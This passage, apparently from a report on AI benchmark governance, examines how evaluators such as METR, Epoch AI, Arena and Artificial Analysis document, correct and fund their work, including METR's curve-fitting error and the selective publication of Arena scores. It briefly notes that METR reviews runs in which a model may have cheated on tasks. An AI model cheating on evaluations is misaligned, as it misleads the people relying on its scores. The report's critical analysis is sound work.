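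Reviewers would probably ask about the weights. A model that is 8 points ahead of another in science, 6 points behind in coding and level elsewhere leads the Index by half a point when the four categories count equally. It would trail by 0.2 points if coding counted for 30% and science for 20%. Neither weighting is wrong, and readers can try their own because the company publishes the weights and the separate scores. They have less reason to accept its description of the Index as "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric", the kind of claim reviewers ask authors to support or remove.

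Outside reviewers might also ask about AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that Artificial Analysis built itself and that counts for 15% of the overall score. Some AI judges compare two submissions and pick the better one, while others check a single submission against a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis combines the results into a chess-style rating, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A model rated 1,500 therefore earns half of the 15 points available. The company draws its judges from panels of three models by different developers, to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family. It has released a smaller example version of the test, so outsiders can at least see what the tasks are like.

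Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its evaluations and explains what changed in some of them. In version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, it changed how it calculates ratings and reported that the scores shifted but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Readers comparing scores from different dates therefore need to check the version number.

Scale AI, which also runs leaderboards, helped organise Humanity's Last Exam, but *Nature*'s review of that benchmark doesn't cover Scale AI's other tests. The company Vals AI tests models on professional work such as law and finance. If it runs a peer-reviewed benchmark alongside a test of its own, the review doesn't cover its own test.

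### Open records at a nonprofit and a government institute

The nonprofit Epoch AI publishes details of its evaluations without a journal's involvement. For most of the benchmarks it runs itself, it releases a log of each run, showing every exchange with the model and how the grading program marked each answer. It also lets anyone download and reuse its results with credit.

Readers can use these logs to answer questions that they couldn't answer from a table of scores. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, guessing should give about 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged only 15% over 16 runs. Epoch AI explains that the marking program gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can do worse than chance even if it knows some of the science. Readers can check this explanation by reading the answers in the logs, which show much more than a conference reviewer usually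 sees.

Epoch AI withholds the logs for one mathematics benchmark because of copyright discussions. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, it shows only the runs on 10 public questions, since the full logs would reveal the rest. The task definitions it publishes are "extremely close" to the code it ran, and it plans to identify the exact version used for each result. Until it does, an outsider who gets a slightly different score can't rule out a small difference in the code as the cause.

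Epoch AI gives an email address for feedback, but its account of its benchmarking does not describe any formal outside review. Outsiders can still check a good deal of the work using the published logs, but nobody has a duty to read them, whereas a journal assigns someone to read the paper.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has opened an important part of its method to inspection. It develops Inspect, free evaluation software whose code anyone can read. Epoch AI also uses Inspect, as does METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete.

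METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect in January 2026 and compared the two by running the same tasks through both with five models (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, while the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes were small relative to the margins of error. In a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them.

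This was a demanding practical test of Inspect by people who had a reason to care about the result, though not a formal review. When several organisations depend on the same software, they have a fair chance of finding its faults. That scrutiny doesn't cover how a government institute uses the software, such as which questions and settings it chooses.

### METR's reviewed paper and its current estimates

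METR took its best-known method through peer review. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preprint in March 2025 and appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025. METR had already sought outside comments, and Kwa and colleagues thank 22 named people for feedback on drafts, including five for substantial feedback. Such readers can be very useful, but METR chose them, and unlike conference reviewers they could not block the paper's publication. At least two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Rif A. Saurous, have since worked with METR.

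The paper introduced the "50% time horizon". If a model's horizon is two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time the model itself spends working.

To get this number, Kwa and colleagues first worked out how long people take to do 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects lasting many hours. They used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the times for 21 tasks that no one had been timed on. Each model then tried each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and read off the task length at which that chance is 50%. They found that the horizon of the best models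 had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR replaced the measure's original tasks with a larger set, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. Many of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts. Audits have found the same kinds of faults in other benchmarks, and these were in a task set whose paper had just passed review at NeurIPS.

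The new tasks changed the estimated horizons of some models considerably. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR explains that the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the quantity it is estimating has also changed slightly. METR considers the new set better overall, which is probably right, but NeurIPS's reviewers did not assess the new tasks.

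METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. This weakness has become more important as models improve, because the horizons of the best models depend heavily on these long tasks.

METR publishes its analysis code and raw run results. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated list of updates and describes the checks METR makes before publishing an estimate. Programs and people flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores. This review is internal, and outsiders can't fully repeat it because most of the tasks are private. In May 2026, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,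 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results with a new account of the methods and robustness checks. METR published that update on its own website, as it does with most of its routine results.

### The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The dated list has only one line about the correction, but METR published a detailed explanation by Alexander Barry on 20 March.

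The fitted curve has two unknowns for each model. One is h, the 50% time horizon. The other is β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the chance is 80% on a 2-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted each model's successes and failures, but its program multiplied the measure of fit by 10, subtracted β² and looked for the highest result. A steeper curve has a larger β, so this method favoured flatter curves even when they fitted somewhat worse. Statisticians call this regularization, and it can be useful when there is too little data to trust an unrestrained fit. Barry writes that pulling the slope toward zero was "not well motivated" here.

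The effect on h depends on where the data are. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results mainly fix the upper part of the curve. Suppose they show that it succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9 while the curve still passes through that 80% point, it reaches 50% at about 9.3 hours. The penalty has raised the horizon by 17% without any change in the model's results.

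For a weak model, the results mainly determine the lower part of the curve, so the error lowers its estimated horizon instead of raising it. If the model succeeds on 20% of 20-minute tasks, a β of 1 puts its horizon at 5 minutes and a β of 0.9 at about 4.3. The mistake therefore tended to make old models look a little weaker and new ones stronger, which exaggerated progress between them. METR found that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so some of the old figures were as much as 25% too high. METR fixed the problem by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, so the penalty now has no practical effect.

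Neither Barry nor METR's list of updates identifies who found the mistake. The finder may have been a staff member or an outsider using the public code. METR disclosed the correction in its *Progress Report* (2026), listing it among its outputs alongside its new task set.

Peer review did not prevent this error and was unlikely to catch it. METR was already using the penalty when NeurIPS accepted the paper, and continued to use it until March 2026. If a reviewer questioned it, METR kept it anyway. The paper's main formula omits the penalty, so a reader would have had to find it in the discussion of other settings or in the code.

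A statistically knowledgeable reviewer could have asked why there was a penalty at all. Kwa and colleagues could reasonably have answered that they had varied its strength from 0.01 to 0.2, along with other choices, and reported that the trend was "not sensitive" to it. The best model in the paper, o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and many tasks were shorter or longer than that, which helped constrain the curve.

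By early 2026, METR's task set had few tasks longer than the best models' time horizons. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and no task was longer than 30 hours. With so little data beyond the horizon, a small change in the slope of the fitted curve could change the estimate a lot. So a choice that had done little harm in the paper began to matter after the review was over. A conference reviews a paper only once, but METR uses the same program to test each new model, so someone would have had to recheck the program as the models improved.

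The mistake was also small compared with the uncertainty that METR already reported. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A 20% correction is well inside that range, and treating the central figure as precise was a bigger mistake than METR's.

Barry then found several other choices that could matter as much. The curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record produced a lower score because the failures on easy tasks had made the curve too flat, as the penalty had done.

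| Choice or source of uncertainty | Possible effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Using a different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |

Only the first row of the table describes a mistake. The others describe limits in the data or choices on which competent statisticians could differ. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and reviewers cannot remove it by correcting a formula. Building more long tasks and timing people on them would help, but this is slow and expensive.

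Because METR releases its data, other people have examined these choices too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculates METR's chart from the public data and also fits different statistical models to it. The paper finds that how long a task takes people is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI models, though the relationship has a kink for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. It tests only METR's analysis, because it does not include new runs of the AI models.

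Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), focused on how long people took to complete the tasks. METR averages the times from successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, even if only one or two people succeeded. The writer, who posts under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

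This correction goes in the opposite direction from most of Barry's, which is a good reason not to simply subtract a third from METR's figures. ErnestScribbler also asked METR for more data to test whether it had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time. The public data are not enough to tell. Still, an outsider could identify a possible fault, test most of what related to it and say what data were missing, without an invitation from a journal or METR.

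### The organisations compared

The table covers the four organisations whose methods are described most fully above. "No review found" does not mean that no review took place.

| Question | Arena | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it explain its method? | Academic papers and a policy page | Its own methodology page | Its own benchmarking page | A conference paper, web pages and technical notes |
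| Has the method had peer review? | Yes, the founding paper at ICML 2024 | No review found for the Index; one component draws on a benchmark reviewed at *Nature* | No review found | Yes, the founding paper at NeurIPS 2025 |
| What has changed since that review? | The mix of votes, the formula and the range of leaderboards | Not applicable | Not applicable | The tasks, the software and the curve fitting |
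| Which code is public? | Ranking code | Agent harness | Task definitions, very close to the code used | Analysis code |
| Which data are public? | A fraction of the data | Some test data, including a sample of AA-Briefcase | Results and most run logs; few for FrontierMath | Raw results; about 15% of the tasks |
| How does it record changes? | Dated log since July 2025, often with reasons | Version numbers, with notes on some changes | No dated log found | Dated list, with separate notes on major changes |
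| How can outsiders contribute? | Users' feedback | No formal process found | Feedback by email | Invited comments on drafts; reanalysis of public data |
| What is an example of a correction? | Steerability score, September 2026 | None found | None found | Curve fitting, March 2026 |

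## What independence from AI developers requires

An evaluation organisation can publish its whole method and still depend on the companies whose models it tests. Developers are often its customers, and they control access to models that are not yet on sale. A developer can influence a score in several ways, and an evaluator may be well protected against some of them and exposed to others. It helps to ask five questions:

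- Who pays? An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason not to offend it.
- Who grants access to the model? Anyone can buy access to a released model, but only the developer can offer an unreleased one, and it can refuse next time.
- Who sees the questions? A developer that has them can train on them or prepare for them in less direct ways.
- Who can withhold a result? A contract may let a developer block a bad score.
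- Who chooses what to publish? If a developer tests ten versions of a model and shows one score, the choice flatters the model even if the evaluator measured all ten correctly.

A company can pay for a test without having any say over the result, and an evaluator that takes no money from developers may still rely on them for early access.

### Customers on the leaderboard

Artificial Analysis earns its money from the industry it measures. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described the business in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Businesses subscribe to reports that help them choose models, and AI developers pay for private benchmarking, but Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website". Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions for AI labs and enterprises from $3,000 a quarter. It also offered "AI Launch Support", which includes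 performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation".

Artificial Analysis lists models for free, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest. But it also sells launch support to labs that want good scores, and it wants their repeat business. This is a reason for caution, though it isn't evidence that the company has raised anyone's score. The incentive is stronger the more of its revenue comes from developers.

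Artificial Analysis has a better safeguard on access. Developers sometimes give it a private connection to a model, and a dishonest developer could put a stronger model behind that connection than the one it sells. So the company also tests the public service, using accounts that developers can't trace to it. Hill-Smith calls this a "mystery shopper" policy and told Latent Space that no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat. The check works only once the model is on sale, so it can't catch cheating before a pre-release score is published.

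In September 2025, Arena started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge their models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million by June, though this income is not guaranteed because customers pay by usage. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Roof and Drew, names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

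Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that it competes "for the same dollar" as the data-labelling companies that help developers refine their models. Arena therefore sells developers help with improving the models it ranks. In *LMArena*, a profile published by an investment firm's research arm, Zhang warns that this may push the company to favour large customers. Arena also has a strong reason not to, because its service would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting the rankings. But that only deters favouritism that outsiders have a fair chance of detecting.

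### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. The problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to rule out contamination. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but this became public only after the announcement.

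Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except that Epoch AI would withhold those for a set of 50 problems still in preparation. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.

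Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

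Epoch AI kept control over publishing results but gave up control of the problems. In the LessWrong forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One reader replied, "Get that agreement in writing." Even if OpenAI kept the promise, it could have used the problems to compare training methods or choose between versions of a model, though none of this shows that it did.

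In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to the plan for the 50 problems because OpenAI would own even these problem statements. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. This is a good objection, because withholding the solutions stops a developer from training on the official answers, but the developer could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

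Later results give some evidence on whether access helped. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 10-point gap, and a real advantage of that size would be hard to confirm.

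Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems, comes closer to what Romer asked for, because OpenAI has only 28 of its 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 it doesn't have. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of those were among the 20. These numbers are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's models do well mainly because the company has the problems.

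OpenAI's ownership also makes the benchmark harder to audit. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. An outside auditor would have needed OpenAI's consent to look for those errors in the commissioned problems.

Epoch AI has since changed its terms for new benchmarks. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's sole access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in its models' results on the benchmark. Sevilla promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access and name the funders at release.

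FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, follows these rules. It consists of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program called a verifier that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells access to the verifiers to anyone, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem, though a developer with a verifier can check unlimited attempts. Its rivals can now buy the same advantage, which they could not do with the original FrontierMath.

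Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose listed grants to Epoch AI since 2022 total about $48 million. This makes Epoch AI less dependent on developers but more dependent on one donor. It still does paid work for developers, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It lists these projects without the amounts, so readers can't work out how much of its income comes from developers. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

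### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The main dispute at Arena has been over who chooses what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million Arena "battles" (contests between two models), covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2025 conference.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. To count these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private models from academic labs. The abstract of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, no longer names Meta on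 the NeurIPS site, but it adds that the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

Developers also get data from battles, because they can see what users ask their models for. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Part of the reason was that Arena showed some models more often than others. At the peak, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped using 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and officially listed only 47 as retired.

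The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data to test how much Arena data could help, then evaluated it on ArenaHard, a set of requests resembling those on Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. A developer with plenty of Arena data might therefore rise on the leaderboard without making its model much better at other tasks.

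Several of the critics have interests too, since they work at Cohere, a developer that enters models on Arena and competes with the companies they criticize. They disclose this and say they began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Their co-authors include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

### Why the best of ten scores is too high

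An Arena score has random error because it depends on which users vote and what they ask. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. Any one variant has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

On average, the highest of ten such measurements is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 15 points. The developer can then release that variant with an expected score of 1,215, although it is no better than the other nine. Testing fewer variants or collecting more votes reduces this error, and quadrupling the votes halves it.

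| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess in the best score, standard error of 10 | Expected excess, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

On the chess-style Elo scale, a model with a 15-point lead over another should beat it only about 52% of the time. But many models have similar scores, so a small error can change the ranking. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model in Arena without disclosing that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

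The simulation is less convincing. The preprint gives the benefit as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the assumed spread in the variants' scores.

### Arena's reply and its present rule

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (now Arena), made this point about the simulation and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the last row of the table with a standard error of 5, so both sides accept that the effect exists but disagree about its size. But Arena's current policy allows it to list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. By the same calculation, the best of 50 variants would then score about 19 points too high.

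LMArena also objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, and a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But the overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from such chance differences.

Some of the disagreement about data comes from how each side groups the models. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately from other open models, and the two groups add up to 38.6%. LMArena also replied that the ArenaHard result shows little about real users' votes because an AI model judges the 500 requests. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold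 for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is fair evidence that such data help with Arena-like requests, but it doesn't show how many leaderboard places a developer would gain.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism towards those two companies, but equal rules favour a developer that can afford to produce 27 variants. An auditor with access to LMArena's records could establish how many variants each company tested.

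Under its April 2026 policy, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary "until enough fresh votes have been collected". Fresh votes help because the luck that put one variant ahead of the others will not carry over to them. The selection error would disappear if Arena used only the fresh votes, but it shrinks gradually if Arena combines them with the old ones. For example, if the first 2,000 votes give a score 15 points too high, the combined score would still be about 8 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes and less than 3 points too high after 10,000.

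The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough. In 2025, LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only for models whose developers had tested more than ten in parallel. The present rule covers more models but is harder for outsiders to check. A developer can also advertise a preliminary score on launch day, when most people are paying attention.

Developers may still test several variants and withdraw an unreleased one, and Arena shares the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it completes the test and publishes the score. Fresh votes can't correct for a developer choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena defends this choice, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable if the reader wants the model that voters prefer, but the same variant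 may be no better at, say, checking a contract.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the scores of all variants, including withdrawn ones, and limit each provider to perhaps three private tests at a time. They also asked for fairer sampling, the same retirement rules for open and proprietary models, and a full list of retired models. Arena now keeps such a list. It may be reluctant to publish every private score, since developers might then stop submitting unreleased models. It could instead publish the number of variants tested for each released model, which would let readers estimate the selection error without revealing developers' plans.

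### Paying evaluators and guaranteeing access

Pooled funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one customer. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps along with governments or insurers, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators. No developer could then punish an evaluator for a bad score by taking its business elsewhere. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

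A few large developers could still jointly put pressure on a pooled fund if they supplied most of its money. Companies that refused to pay would benefit from the results anyway, and whoever ran the fund would have great influence over which tests exist. Disclosure would be cheaper and could start sooner. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Evaluation organisations could adopt similar rules for benchmark scores.

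Guaranteed access would limit a developer's power to shut out an evaluator it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues write that developers now usually grant special access through individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In 2025, Epoch AI was hesitant to test unreleased models because confidentiality agreements might stop it from sharing what it learned. It later tested GPT-5.4 before release and published the results, including the comparison with problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

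Developers have some good reasons to resist a general right to early access. An unreleased model is commercially sensitive and may be dangerous, and every additional tester increases the risk of a leak. Somebody would also have to decide which evaluators qualify. But these objections hardly apply to a model that is already on sale. To check the scores in a release post, evaluators mainly need the right to buy access on normal terms and publish what they find. They also need to know the exact version and settings the developer used. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith.

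### Whether auditors would check benchmark scores

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outside experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has taken on trust. They recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at its risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

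These levels would be more informative than the word "audited" alone, but higher levels cost more and require a company to reveal more. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise and that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A company might also advertise an audit of its security as if it covered everything in the release post.

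These audits would cover benchmark scores only when the scores support a claim about safety or security. For example, a developer might cite a low score on a test of hacking skills as evidence that a model is safe to release. An auditor would then have good reason to check how the developer ran the test and whether it left out higher scores. A coding score used only to attract customers would normally be outside the audit. The same auditors could check it with much the same access, but a developer or regulator would have to add it to the audit.

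## What happened when published scores were measured again

Some outsiders have measured published scores again, but their results are easy to misread. A ten-point gap between the published and new scores usually has a cause other than chance, but a one-point gap may not.

### How close a second score should be

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. It describes how far the score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If someone repeats the test with 500 new questions, both scores have an error of about this size, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.1 points.

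A team that reruns the same 500 questions should get a closer match, because the two scores then differ only through the model's inconsistency. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of five-eighths of the questions and a 0.1 chance of solving each of the others, so its expected score is 60%. The variance is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, for every question, and the standard error of one run's score is √(0.09/500), or about 1.3 points. The standard error of the gap between two runs is about 1.9 points, so even a gap of 3 or 4 points would not be very surprising.

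The two calculations are compatible. The first used a variance of 0.24 per question, of which 0.09 comes from the model's inconsistency between runs and 0.15 from some questions being harder than others. Averaging many runs reduces only the 0.09. With 16 runs, the error that applies to new questions falls from 2.2 points to about 1.8, and more runs would not bring it below 1.7.

Outsiders usually don't know how consistently a model answers each question, but they can still use the simple formula as an upper limit on run-to-run error. The error reaches 2.2 points only if the model has a 60% chance of solving each question, and it falls to zero if the model always solves the same 300 questions and always fails the rest.

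### Rebuilding OpenAI's harness

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and reported that it solved 60.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting. Anyone could download the model, but OpenAI had disclosed little about the harness or the tools it gave the model. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, knew of no one outside OpenAI who had reproduced the scores the model got with tools, so he tried to work out the missing details.

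Public logs showed that the larger gpt-oss-120b had tried 860 times to use a tool called `apply_patch`, which its harness did not offer. Mavrin suspected that the model had learned to do this in training. To find other tools like this, Mavrin gave the smaller model prompts with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to use. When asked to list its tools, the model named more than 170, most of them made up, so Mavrin kept only those it had also tried to use. That left a short list of tools for running commands, listing folders, searching, opening files and editing them.

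Mavrin then built a harness that offers these tools and passes messages in Harmony, the format OpenAI used in training. Most other software converts Harmony into a more common format, which may lose information. The first three rows of the table show the results. The last two rows come from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where the models ran in a general-purpose harness.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Second score | Harness for the second score |
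|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | Mavrin's |
| gpt-oss-20b, SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | Mavrin's |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 with tools | 90.4% | 91.7% | Mavrin's |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | 26% | General-purpose |
| Devstral Small 2, SWE-bench Verified | 68.0% | 56.4% | General-purpose |

The first two matches are closer than two runs of the same model would usually be, so luck probably helped. Mavrin also ran all 500 problems, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed set of 477. OpenAI's 60.7% would have been between 57.9% and 62.5% on the full benchmark, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems the model solved. At the high setting, Mavrin restarted attempts that reached the text length limit, which may have raised the score slightly.

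Mavrin knew the target scores and could have kept adjusting the harness until the results matched. This is less of a concern because the tools came from the model's own behaviour and one harness matched three different scores. The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's scores were real. It also shows that failed reproductions can mislead, since anyone who relied on the leaderboard's 26% could have concluded that OpenAI had greatly exaggerated.

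But finding this out took unusual patience. OpenAI could have saved Mavrin the work by publishing the tool list and harness with the model.

### Gaps with other causes

Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch AI reports that it ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Both scores come from the same 198 questions, so only run-to-run error matters. The formula gives a standard error of at most 3.4 points for a single run and 0.9 for an average of 16, or about 3.5 for the gap between the two. The 10-point gap is nearly three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

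Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap, but it can't identify which ones because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. When it later varied both for gpt-oss on the same test, they made little difference. The older Claude model may have been more sensitive to them, or something else may have differed. A few more lines of detail in the original announcement might have explained the gap.

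An older discrepancy has a clearer cause, the use of different test harnesses. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Every Eval Ever* that two standard harnesses gave Meta's LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Neither score was fraudulent, and both were labelled MMLU.

Batzner and colleagues are building a shared database of evaluation results, and they used it to compare scores question by question. They reran three small open models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford University project that publishes its models' answers, then matched the old and new questions by text. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

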